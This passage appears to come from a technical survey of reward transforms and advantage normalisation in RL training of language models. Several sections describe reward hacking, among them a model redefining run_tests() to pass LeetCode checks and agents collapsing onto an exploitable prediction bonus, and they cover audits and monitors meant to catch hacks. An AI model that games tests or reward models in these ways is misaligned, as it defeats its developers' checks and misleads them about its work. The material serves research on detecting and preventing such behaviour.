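C still has the highest reward after a square-root transform, but its lead no longer outweighs the penalty for moving so far from the reference model. Cutting β from 2 to 0.36 would restore C's share to 99.2%, so a β that suits one transform can be far too strong or too weak for another. After clipping, B is nine times as likely as C whatever the β, so C's share can't exceed 10%.

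### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues derived a transform from an explicit goal. They wanted the trained model to produce answers as the reference model would if it could only give good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer should then be proportional to

π_ref(answer) × P(good | answer)

Comparing this with the optimum for β = 1 gives f = log P(good | answer). They count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The Bradley–Terry model supplies that probability, and the transform follows:

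f(r) = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference answer's score. Subtracting it removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. For other values of β, the same transform raises the probability of being good to the power 1/β.

The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line well below the reference score and almost flat well above it. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on log-sigmoid scores multiplies them by about 1.01.

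The transform also gives a way to combine several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements on each property are independent for a given answer, the sum of the transformed scores is the log-probability that the answer is good in every respect. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed scores favour the first answer, which has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, against 45% for the second.

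Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using PPO and a range of KL penalties. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness, at the score of a standard refusal. Two other models judged the results, and training on transformed scores beat training on raw scores at every distance from the starting model. The transform also reduced two known ways to exploit the reward model, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

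With the two properties combined, the transform helped even when the policy had barely moved, so avoiding exploitation of the reward model cannot explain the whole gain. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference. The formula for π* predicts this, because a constant for each prompt cancels against Z. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made results worse.

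The reference score determines how strongly training favours excellent responses. In the running example with β = 2, C ends up with 1.4% of the probability if the reference score is 1, but 46% if it is 10. Wang and colleagues advise choosing a reference score that the model can reach and at which the reward model is still reliable.

### Preference As Reward

A year later, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed dropping the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

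f(r) = σ(r − r_ref)

or its average over several reference answers. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. It always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. It is steepest where the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts, and flattens as answers improve.

Fu and colleagues argue that a bounded reward mainly helps PPO's *critic*, a second model that learns the baseline. Very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and its errors make the advantages unstable. Fu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the variance of the total reward, but with their settings that bound is a million, so the training curves are better evidence than the theorem.

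They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. After one pass through the data, another language model compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below adjust for answer length, and MT-Bench rates conversations from 0 to 10:

| Transform | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
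| Starting model | 50% | 4.56 |
| None | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Divide by running standard deviation after centring | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clip to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescale to 0–1 using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained on raw scores had learned to write nonsense that the reward model scored highly. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one such policy produced a string of technical and poetic phrases with almost no meaning. Clipping was no better, possibly because its limits were tied to the running mean, so they rose with the policy's scores.

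All of these runs used the same weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.005). The sigmoid's slope is at most a quarter, so PAR shrinks changes in the score at least fourfold, making the same penalty at least four times as strong relative to those changes as it is with raw scores. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score but improved the win rate. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty rather than the shape of the curve.

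In a second pass through the training data, PAR's win rate stayed high, while the win rates fell for rescaling scores to 0–1 and for averaging several reward models. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preference matched the trend in the judged win rate only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference. Beyond that point, higher scores were little guide to quality.

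The results on other models were mixed. With PPO on a second dataset, training on raw scores eventually collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either raw scores or PAR. The benefit of PAR was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better, at 84% compared with 81% for PAR.

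GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also undo some of the flattening. Two answers that score 5 and 7 above the reference get PAR rewards of 0.993 and 0.999, but if they are the only two in the group, GRPO still gives them advantages of −1 and +1.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the best win rate reached during training. It mainly helps by keeping quality near its peak for longer, so the developer does not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

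### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the penalty can fail completely if very large errors are common enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The measured score is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* here if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

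The proof builds such a policy directly. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average score rises by roughly c or more, because a probability of c/t multiplies scores of at least t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log((c/t)/P(U > t))

where P(U > t) is the reference model's chance of exceeding t. In a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero.

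The table uses c = 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of exceeding t is 1/t², and the average score rises by about 20 at every threshold. In the light-tailed case, the chance is e^(−t), and the average rises by about 10.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
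| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

If the score distribution has a heavy tail, the policy can behave almost exactly like the reference model, give an answer with far too high a score once in a million attempts, and still get a much higher average score. If true value is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference model's average as the divergence approaches zero, so in that limit the gain in the measured score is entirely error. The formula for π* also fails when the score is heavy-tailed, because Z is infinite for every β.

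The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit.

The two reward models examined looked light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for overrated text found only modest scores, on text so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The assumption that reward errors are independent of true quality is less plausible. In earlier experiments, stronger optimisation against a reward model lowered true quality, which suggests that large errors tend to come with poor answers.

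### What a bound prevents

A bounded transform rules out the catastrophic case. If every transformed reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average transformed reward to √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.0013, the policy can gain at most about 0.025, compared with 20 without the bound.

The bound must apply to each answer's score separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average score would make things worse. A few enormous errors could bring the average close to the sigmoid's maximum, and the policy would then do best by staying as close as possible to the reference model in everything else.

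A policy can still gain by exploiting the reward model's errors when the reward is bounded. Suppose ordinary answers have a PAR reward of 0.5, good answers have a reward of 0.9 and a reference probability of 10%, and a worthless answer that the reward model scores too highly has a reward of 0.999 and a reference probability of 0.01%. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the worthless answer only 0.2% of the probability under PAR, but almost all of it with raw scores. The share under PAR rises to 12% at β = 0.02, 95% at β = 0.01 and almost 100% at β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used in their experiments. Their runs stopped long before reaching such an optimum, which fits their description of PAR as delaying the exploitation of errors.

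The same flattening applies to answers that deserve their scores. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a system with bounded rewards has no incentive to consider very large gains or losses. If the reference score is 1, PAR gives C a reward of about 1 whether its score is 20 or 20,000. A function of the score alone treats an accurate 20 and a mistaken 20 identically, so a developer who expects rare, very valuable answers needs a better way to find scoring errors.

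### Quantile rewards

Another approach ranks each answer against the reference model's answers to the same prompt. An answer's *quantile reward* is the share of those reference answers that score no higher. An answer that beats 99% of them gets 0.99, regardless of the prompt or the reward model's units.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (*InfAlign*, 2024) use nearly the same quantity, with ties counted as half, and call it the *calibrated reward*. On its own, it maximises the ordinary win rate under a KL penalty. They then apply a second transform that depends on how people will use the model. High quantiles matter most if a user will keep the best of N answers, while low quantiles matter most if an attacker will try N times to get a harmful answer. They prove that, for any such procedure, training with some transformed reward and a KL penalty gives the best win rate for a given penalty. They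 report that transforms designed for these two cases improve win rates measured after the selection by up to 3–8% over existing methods.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles to solve a practical problem. Their method, QRPO, trains the model to match π* directly, one answer at a time, which requires Z. With normally distributed raw scores and a typical β, estimating Z would take more than 10^40 samples per prompt, because rare high scores dominate the average. Quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when scores are finely graded, so Z is known exactly:

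Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

At the start of training, QRPO raises an answer's probability only if its reward quantile is above β × log Z. This threshold is 0.77 for β = 0.1 and 0.95 for β = 0.01, so QRPO reinforces about the top 23% of the reference model's answers in the first case and about the top 5% in the second.

The formula also limits how much more likely a rare answer can become. The ratio π*(a)/π_ref(a) is at most exp(1/β)/Z, or about 1/β. With β = 0.1, an answer can become at most about ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, whereas a sigmoid reward with the same β allows a factor of up to 22,000. If the reference model produces a worthless but highly scored answer 0.01% of the time, the optimal QRPO policy produces it at most about 0.1% of the time.

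A brilliant answer faces the same limit, but how strongly it is favoured is more predictable. On every prompt, the best 1% of the reference model's answers get 9.5% of the probability in the optimal policy at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.01. A developer can therefore choose how strongly to favour rare, high-scoring answers without knowing the range of the scores. As with ranking within a group, though, the margin by which an answer outscores the others has no effect.

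Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses only which answer won, SimPO is a variant that adjusts for length, and REBEL uses the difference in scores. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, for two models and two training sets, and the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems:

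| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, though sometimes by a small margin. The experiments did not test QRPO with a different kind of reward, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from quantiles and how much from learning from single answers.

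The chat results also used very rough quantile estimates, because Matrenok and colleagues compared each training answer with only one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference answer, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so training cannot distinguish a good answer from an outstanding one. Distinguishing the top 1% from the rest would take at least 100 reference answers per prompt. More reference answers improved results when the training answers came from the reference model.

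Their best chat results came from β = 0.0003, which allows an answer to become more than 3,000 times as likely. Training with such small values improved the model quickly at first, but quality later fell sharply. For models that do many kinds of task, they recommend a larger β and several rounds of training, each with fresh answers.

As β shrinks, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-ranked answers, and ranking does not remove scoring errors from the top. Suppose that 10% of answers are excellent and score 5, while 0.1% are worthless and score 100 by mistake. Worthless answers then make up 2% of the top-scoring 5%, half of the top 0.2% and all of the top 0.1%. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that, when errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to the average of all answers as the selection threshold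 rises. No increasing transform can prevent this, because it leaves the same answers at the top.

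## When the rare high reward is a reward hack

A reward hack usually starts as a rare behaviour with a high reward, just as a real discovery does. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make the hack spread faster or slower, depending on the kind of reward.

### Equal rewards, equal updates

If a hack and a correct answer to the same prompt both earn a reward of 1, they get the same advantage. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that keeping better records of the training run does not help tell hacks from correct answers. They consider an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. If the checker accepts the same answers in two cases, one where all of them are correct and one where some are hacks, then the prompts, sampled answers, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution in both, so an alarm based on them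 goes off equally often.

They also prove that no adjustment based only on those records can guarantee fewer hacks without making correct answers less likely. The records would look the same if the correct answers and the hacks swapped places, so an update that suppresses the hacks in one case would suppress the correct answers in the other. The proof does not apply to a developer with outside knowledge, such as a better check that is practical for some answers.

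When rewards are equal, the more common behaviour is reinforced more, just as a familiar solution to a problem is reinforced more than an unfamiliar one. In a softmax policy with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, the hack's share of accepted answers therefore grows only if it is already above half. In a neural network, answers share parameters, so the hack's share can grow from a lower level. Moya and colleagues show that this can happen if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacks even more. As with grading mistakes, the risk is greatest on hard prompts, where honest successes are rare and hacks can more easily outnumber them.

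*Steering RL Training* (2025) shows how quickly a rare hack can become common. Qwen3-4B was trained on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, and the model could replace this function by defining its own version in its answer. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. At that rate, about one in five training steps, with 256 rollouts each, would contain an attempt. Yet in every observed run, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. In evaluation, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they gave a correct answer but still defined their own test function. These runs all used GRPO, so they do not show whether dividing by the standard deviation made hacking spread faster.

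### The weight of a lone hack

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and groups have 16 rollouts. The table compares a single reward hack on a prompt that the model otherwise fails with an honest success on a prompt that it solves half the time.

| Rollout | Mean-centring only | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hack, fifteen failures | +0.94 | +3.87 |
| Each of eight successes, eight failures | +0.50 | +1.00 |
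| Ratio | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Normalisation doubles the weight of the hack relative to the honest success. A lone honest success on the hard prompt would get the same 3.87, so normalisation favours rare successes in general. Hacks may benefit more because the same trick can work on many prompts. Replacing the test function works on almost any programming problem, whereas a correct solution to one problem may not help with the next. Updates from many hard prompts can therefore all reinforce the same hack.

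Once the hack is common, dividing by the standard deviation also penalises honest failures more heavily. In a group with fifteen hacks and one honest failure, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, compared with −0.94 under mean-centring only. If the honest attempt succeeds, all 16 rewards are equal, so the policy does not change.

When scores are unbounded, normalisation instead limits how strongly a reward hack is reinforced. If a reward model gives nonsense an enormous score, dividing by the group's standard deviation still caps its advantage at 3.87 in a group of 16, whereas mean-centring alone sets no limit. Bounding the scores, as in preference training, also limits the reinforcement.

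### Correcting rewards after an audit

Two studies of exploitable rewards compared runs that differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. In one, *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who has a check that takes few resources but that the model can fool, and a reliable check that takes too many resources to run on every answer. They call each use of the reliable check an audit.

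One of their two environments was Countdown-Code, where a model writes an arithmetic expression to reach a target number and can cheat by changing the target. An answer that passes the quick check earns a reward of 1.2, and a well-formed answer that fails earns 0.2. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 40 steps in groups of 8, starting from a version that already cheated in about a quarter of its answers. They audited 28% of the passing answers and wanted cheating answers to earn −0.8.

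Giving −0.8 only to the hacks that the audit catches would leave the others with their full 1.2. An *inverse-probability correction* compensates by making the penalty on each caught hack larger:

reward of a caught hack = 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94

The average reward for a hack is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8. If advantages are only mean-centred, they are linear in the rewards, so these rewards also give the same average update as auditing every passing answer would.

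Normalisation breaks this equality because the standard deviation depends on whether the audit catches a hack. A reward of −5.94 greatly increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty. Take a group with four hacks and four honest failures in which the audit catches one hack. The caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, close to the lowest value their code allows in a group of 8. The other three hacks get +0.59 each, still more than the honest failures, which get +0.17. Averaged over which hacks the audit catches, the advantage of a hack in this group is:

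| Audit | Mean-centring only | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.94 |
| 28% of passing answers, with the correction | −0.50 | +0.03 |
| All passing answers | −0.50 | −0.94 |

With normalisation, the correction removes most of the reinforcement of hacks but does not push the policy away from them. In the one run that used both, hacks still made up 19.06% of answers in the last ten steps, against 0.82% in the matching run without normalisation's division step. Two other runs without that step also ended below 1%. The normalised run gave slightly more correct answers than its matching run over those ten steps, 42.5% against 38.7%.

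Other corrections in the same study worked with the division. The main method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, and gives each caught hack −0.8 without enlarging the penalty. A failing answer gets 0.2 and a passing answer gets 1.2, so a caught hack scores as far below a failure as a pass scores above it. If all the passing answers in a group are hacks, the correction flips the sign of every advantage and keeps its size the same, with or without normalisation. Hacking ended below 1% in every Countdown-Code run with the division and at 0.12% or less in the three without it. The runs without the division also had 4 to 11 percentage points more correct answers late in training, though their answers were longer.

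An uncaught hack gets its largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass, so auditing those groups first prevents the most reinforcement of hacking per audit. In the LeetCode environment, this order reduced hacking to below 0.2% in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order left it at 36% to 52% and used almost twice as many audits.

Another method applies the inverse-probability correction after normalisation. It calculates a group's normalised advantages once with the unaudited rewards and once with the audited rewards, then scales up the difference. This makes the average correct, because no later division distorts the scaling. In Countdown-Code, this method reduced hacking to between 0.35% and 2.19%, but accuracy on new problems was 8 to 11.5 points lower than with the main method. The division therefore causes problems when the code adds a very large correction to a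 single reward before normalising.

Normalisation can strengthen a mild penalty. In LeetCode, where failures earn 0.5, the usual reward for a caught hack was −2.5, but −0.25 also suppressed hacking in one run. In a group of only hacks and ordinary failures, any reward below 0.5 for the hacks gives them the same negative advantages after normalisation, while a reward of exactly 0.5 gives every rollout zero advantage. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passing answers at each step, hacking ended at 46% with a reward of 0.5 for caught hacks and at 0.04% with −2.5.

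These experiments trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters for only 40 steps and assumed that the expensive check is reliable. If that check has blind spots, training could push the model towards hacks that exploit them.

### Tiny rewards at full strength

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) is the other study that isolates the effect of the denominator. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator. The agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, with a small penalty for invalid actions. Wang then added an *auxiliary reward*, a small extra reward for behaviour that should help with the main task, in this case predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, this bonus was λ = 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy, so it could total at most 0.1 over a task, one-hundredth of the reward for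 success.

When every rollout in a group fails, the bonus may be the main difference between their rewards. If other differences are negligible, reducing the bonus weight λ does not weaken the bonus's effect on the update, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor leaves normalised advantages unchanged. For example, if four failed rollouts receive bonuses of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, their normalised advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and remain so if λ is cut tenfold. With mean-centring only, the same cut reduces the largest advantage from 0.03 to 0.003. If the fourth rollout had completed the task and received 10 more, the normalised advantages of the other three would all be about −0.58, and the bonus would hardly affect the advantages.

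Wang's training code calculated the standard deviation over all the steps of the four rollouts in a group, up to 200 values, which allows even larger advantages. In groups where every rollout failed, the advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model. These are the average success rates over the last six evaluations of each run:

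| | With standard-deviation normalisation | Mean-centring only |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction bonus | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| Prediction bonus | 1.0% | 51.6% |

The collapse required both the bonus and the division. Agents of all three sizes Wang tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, ended up predicting their observations perfectly, using all 50 available steps and completing no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises does not stay in a dark room.

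Wang attributes the collapse to a feedback loop. The amplified bonus draws the agent towards familiar, predictable situations, which makes success rarer. More groups then consist entirely of failures, so the bonus dominates more updates. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to success rates of 1% or less, as expected from the cancellation. A random bonus with the same variance, which the agent could not influence, lowered the success rate to 23.4% but did not cause a complete collapse. Complete collapse therefore seems to require a bonus that the agent can exploit.

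Removing the division from the start gave the best result. Wang also tried excluding groups in which every rollout failed, which prevented the collapse but reached only 39.6%. The filter for these groups has to use the task reward alone, because the bonus makes their total rewards differ and a filter for identical totals would miss them. Removing the division after a collapse did not help, because the agent no longer completed any tasks and training had no successes to reinforce.

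The comparison in the table is stronger evidence than the audit study's single pair of runs because it includes both controls without the bonus, and the collapse occurred in eleven runs. However, each cell shows only one run, with a quarter of the usual training. Removing the division stopped the bonus from doing harm, but the bonus still did not improve the final success rate.

### Rewards with several components

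The prediction bonus is one case of a more general problem. Developers often add scores for several properties, such as correctness, format and style, before normalising the total. The component that varies most within a group then has the most influence on the advantages, regardless of its importance.

Suppose a translation's reward is the sum of its accuracy and readability scores, which vary independently. Within a group, the standard deviation is 0.05 for accuracy and 0.5 for readability. Readability then accounts for 99% of the variance in the total, so the advantages mostly follow readability. A policy can earn higher rewards by producing fluent mistranslations. Dividing the total by its standard deviation does not help, because it scales both scores by the same factor.

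Normalising each component before adding them gives the two scores equal influence. It also preserves differences that normalising the total removes. Take a group of two rollouts with two right-or-wrong checks:

| Results | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout passes both checks, the other neither | +1 and −1 | +2 and −2 |
| One rollout passes one check, the other neither | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

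However, separate normalisation can amplify a component that barely varies. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and only one, a correct answer, lacks the required format. That answer's correctness advantage is +1 and its format advantage is −3.87, for a total of −2.87. Each wrong answer has the right format and gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74, so the update penalises the badly formatted correct answer more than the wrong ones.

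A developer can make format matter less by giving the normalised format score a weight of 0.1. The badly formatted correct answer then gets 1 − 0.39 = +0.61. If the code applies the weight before normalising the score, the weight cancels out, as λ did in Wang's experiment.

Wang also tested GDPO-style separate normalisation, limiting the prediction bonus's contribution to a small weight λ. This was safer than normalising the sum, as the agents did not collapse. But in a final test on 140 tasks, two runs completed only 27.9% and 32.1%, less than the matching runs without the bonus.

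With mean-centring only, the order of centring and summing makes no difference, because the sum of the centred components equals the centred sum. The developer's weights also keep their intended effect. A component with a large spread still dominates unless its weight is small enough, so the developer has to put the components on comparable scales, for example with fixed constants chosen before training.

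### Penalties before and after normalisation

If a monitor flags a rollout as a likely hack, training code can reduce its reward before normalisation or its advantage afterwards. Suppose the penalty halves the reward or the advantage in a group of 16. The hack's advantage is then:

| Group | No penalty | Reward halved before | Advantage halved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hack, fifteen failures | +3.87 | +3.87 | +1.94 |
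| One hack, seven honest successes, eight failures | +1.00 | +0.06 | +0.50 |

When the group contains honest successes, halving the hack's reward before normalisation works better, because the resulting reward of 0.5 is close to the group mean. When the hack is the only success, this has no effect, since 0.5 is still the highest reward in the group and normalisation restores the hack's full advantage. The penalty can make that advantage negative only by bringing the hack's reward below that of an ordinary failure.

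Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, applied penalties before normalisation. They gave models write access to the code that tested their answers to programming problems. To detect hacks, they measured how strongly a model's internal activations resembled those produced by sentences about taking shortcuts. A rollout with an above-average shortcut score lost either a fixed multiple of that score (an additive penalty) or a proportion of its reward (a multiplicative penalty). A third kind of penalty relied on another language model to judge whether a rollout was a hack. The table gives the share of hacks on test problems:

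| Penalty during training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Judgement by another model | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The size of the penalties helps explain the difference. A successful hack earned 3.5, and code that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. If a hack's shortcut score is one standard deviation above its group's mean, the additive penalty reduces its reward from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still more than a failure earned, while the multiplicative penalty reduces it to −1.6. Halving the strength of the multiplicative penalty would leave the same hack with 0.94, again more than a failure. When Wu and Tang made this change, hacking on Phi-4-mini rose from 24.9% to 84.0%.

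Wu and Tang say it is essential to apply the penalty before normalisation, so that the group's mean and standard deviation reflect it. They do not compare this with applying the penalty afterwards, so their results are better evidence for strong penalties than for any particular order. The table above shows that the better order depends on the rest of the group, and Li and colleagues suppressed most hacking with a correction applied after normalisation.

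### Reducing the influence of suspicious rewards

A suspicious rollout's reward may distort the advantages of the other rollouts in its group, even if training code reduces its own advantage to almost zero. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by obtaining a second score for every rollout, in addition to the training score. If the training score is much higher than the second score, the rollout gets a low reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. The method weights each rollout by its reliability when estimating the group's typical reward, then uses reliability again to limit the rollout's final advantage.

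Their analysis of a single outlier shows why the weight matters at both points. In a group of 16 with one hack and fifteen honest failures, a reliability of 1% for the hack gives:

| Use of reliability | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Multiply the advantage after normalisation | +0.04 | −0.26 |
| Weight the mean, standard deviation and advantage | +0.39 | −0.03 |
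| STAR-GRPO | At most 0.01 in size | At most 0.0007 in size |

If the code only reduces the hack's advantage after normalisation, it still penalises every honest attempt for scoring less than the hack. STAR-GRPO limits both the reinforcement of the hack and the penalty on honest attempts.

Tian and colleagues tested STAR-GRPO on medical questions with Qwen3-4B. One language model scored answers against a list of criteria for training, a second scored them without the list to estimate reliability, and a third scored the final results. The third model's average score was 0.317 with STAR-GRPO and 0.271 with GRPO, although the training score was slightly lower with STAR-GRPO. STAR-GRPO changes the mean estimate, the scaling and the weights together, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation. The method also cannot detect a hack that raises the first two models' scores equally.

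*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes a modification of PPO that needs no second score. The method assumes that if a single token raises the reward dramatically, the policy has probably found a flaw in the reward. At each position, it compares the advantage of the policy's most likely token with the advantages of the tokens the policy samples. If the most likely token's advantage is disproportionately high, the update makes that token less likely.

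The test used GPT-2 small and a reward for positive sentiment, which normally reached about 0.5 but rose to 1 if the text contained the word "Nietzsche". Across 50 models trained with each method, the word appeared in 26% of texts with the modified method and 85% with ordinary PPO. Sentiment excluding the bonus was about the same for both methods. The experiment used a single prompt and an artificial flaw, and even models trained with the modified method started to exploit the bonus near the end of training. The experiment also does not test group normalisation, because PPO learns its baseline with a separate model. The modified method treats an unusually high advantage as a possible sign of reward hacking, so it could suppress a real improvement that depends on a single token.

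## Checking what a training run reinforces

Ratio clipping, length weighting and the optimiser act after the training code computes the advantages, so two rollouts with equal advantages can change the policy by very different amounts.

### Ratio clipping and unlikely tokens

Write ρ for the ratio that PPO and GRPO clip, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout. With a limit of 20%, both methods maximise

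min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the advantage. If A is positive, this expression stops growing once ρ passes 1.2, which is why C's probability got no further push after rising from 0.01 to 0.012 in the earlier example. A token that started at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it. The same goes for every token that starts above 0.83.

*DAPO* (2025) uses the same two starting probabilities, 0.01 and 0.9, to explain why the answers in its first GRPO runs soon became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DLER* (2025) found the same pattern in other training runs, where many of these tokens marked the start of a new reasoning step.

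The limit applies to each token separately and resets with each batch of rollouts. A token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 per batch needs about 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%. The probability of a whole answer can rise faster. If ten of its tokens each become 20% more likely, the answer becomes 6.2 times as likely.

DAPO widens the band to 0.8–1.28, which cuts those 22 batches to 16. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because a lower one would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens down to zero. With the wider band, answers stayed more varied, and the score on the AIME 2024 competition rose slightly, from 36 to 38. The paper added its techniques one after another, so the gain might differ in another order. Dropping prompts on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails added 8 points.

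Most later work also finds that the wider limit keeps entropy up for longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports this for long training runs, and Liu and colleagues found it in models that had already been through alignment training. But *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that tokens at the most uncertain points in an answer still often hit DAPO's limit, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the wider limit only delayed the collapse of entropy.

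Higher entropy also doesn't prove that the model is learning from its rare successes. *POPE* (2026) points out that one or a few updates cannot make a whole successful answer to a hard problem likely. They raise the probability of some of its tokens, such as "Wait" or "maybe", far more than the rest, and lower the probability of tokens that the model used to favour. The model becomes less certain at each step without becoming good at producing the answer.

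### Adam and the scale of the reward

Most training code updates the parameters with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of its square, v, and takes a step of

learning rate × m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. If every reward in the run is ten times larger, the centred advantages and their gradients are too. Then m grows tenfold and v a hundredfold, so the step stays the same. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a whole family of methods related to GRPO.

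They give two exceptions. A KL penalty in the objective becomes weaker relative to larger rewards, and the constant ε matters when gradients are small. ε is usually 0.00000001, but some reinforcement learning code uses 0.00001. With the larger value, a parameter whose gradients are typically 0.00001 takes only half its normal step, and multiplying the rewards by ten raises this to 91%.

The result applies to a factor that stays constant over the whole run. It does not apply to a single batch with unusually large advantages, because that batch changes v as well as m. Suppose a parameter has m = 0 and v = 1, and the next batch gives it one large gradient. Adam's β₂ setting controls how slowly v changes. The table shows the step size in multiples of the learning rate, leaving out the correction Adam makes early in training.

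| Gradient | Step with β₂ = 0.95 | Step with β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
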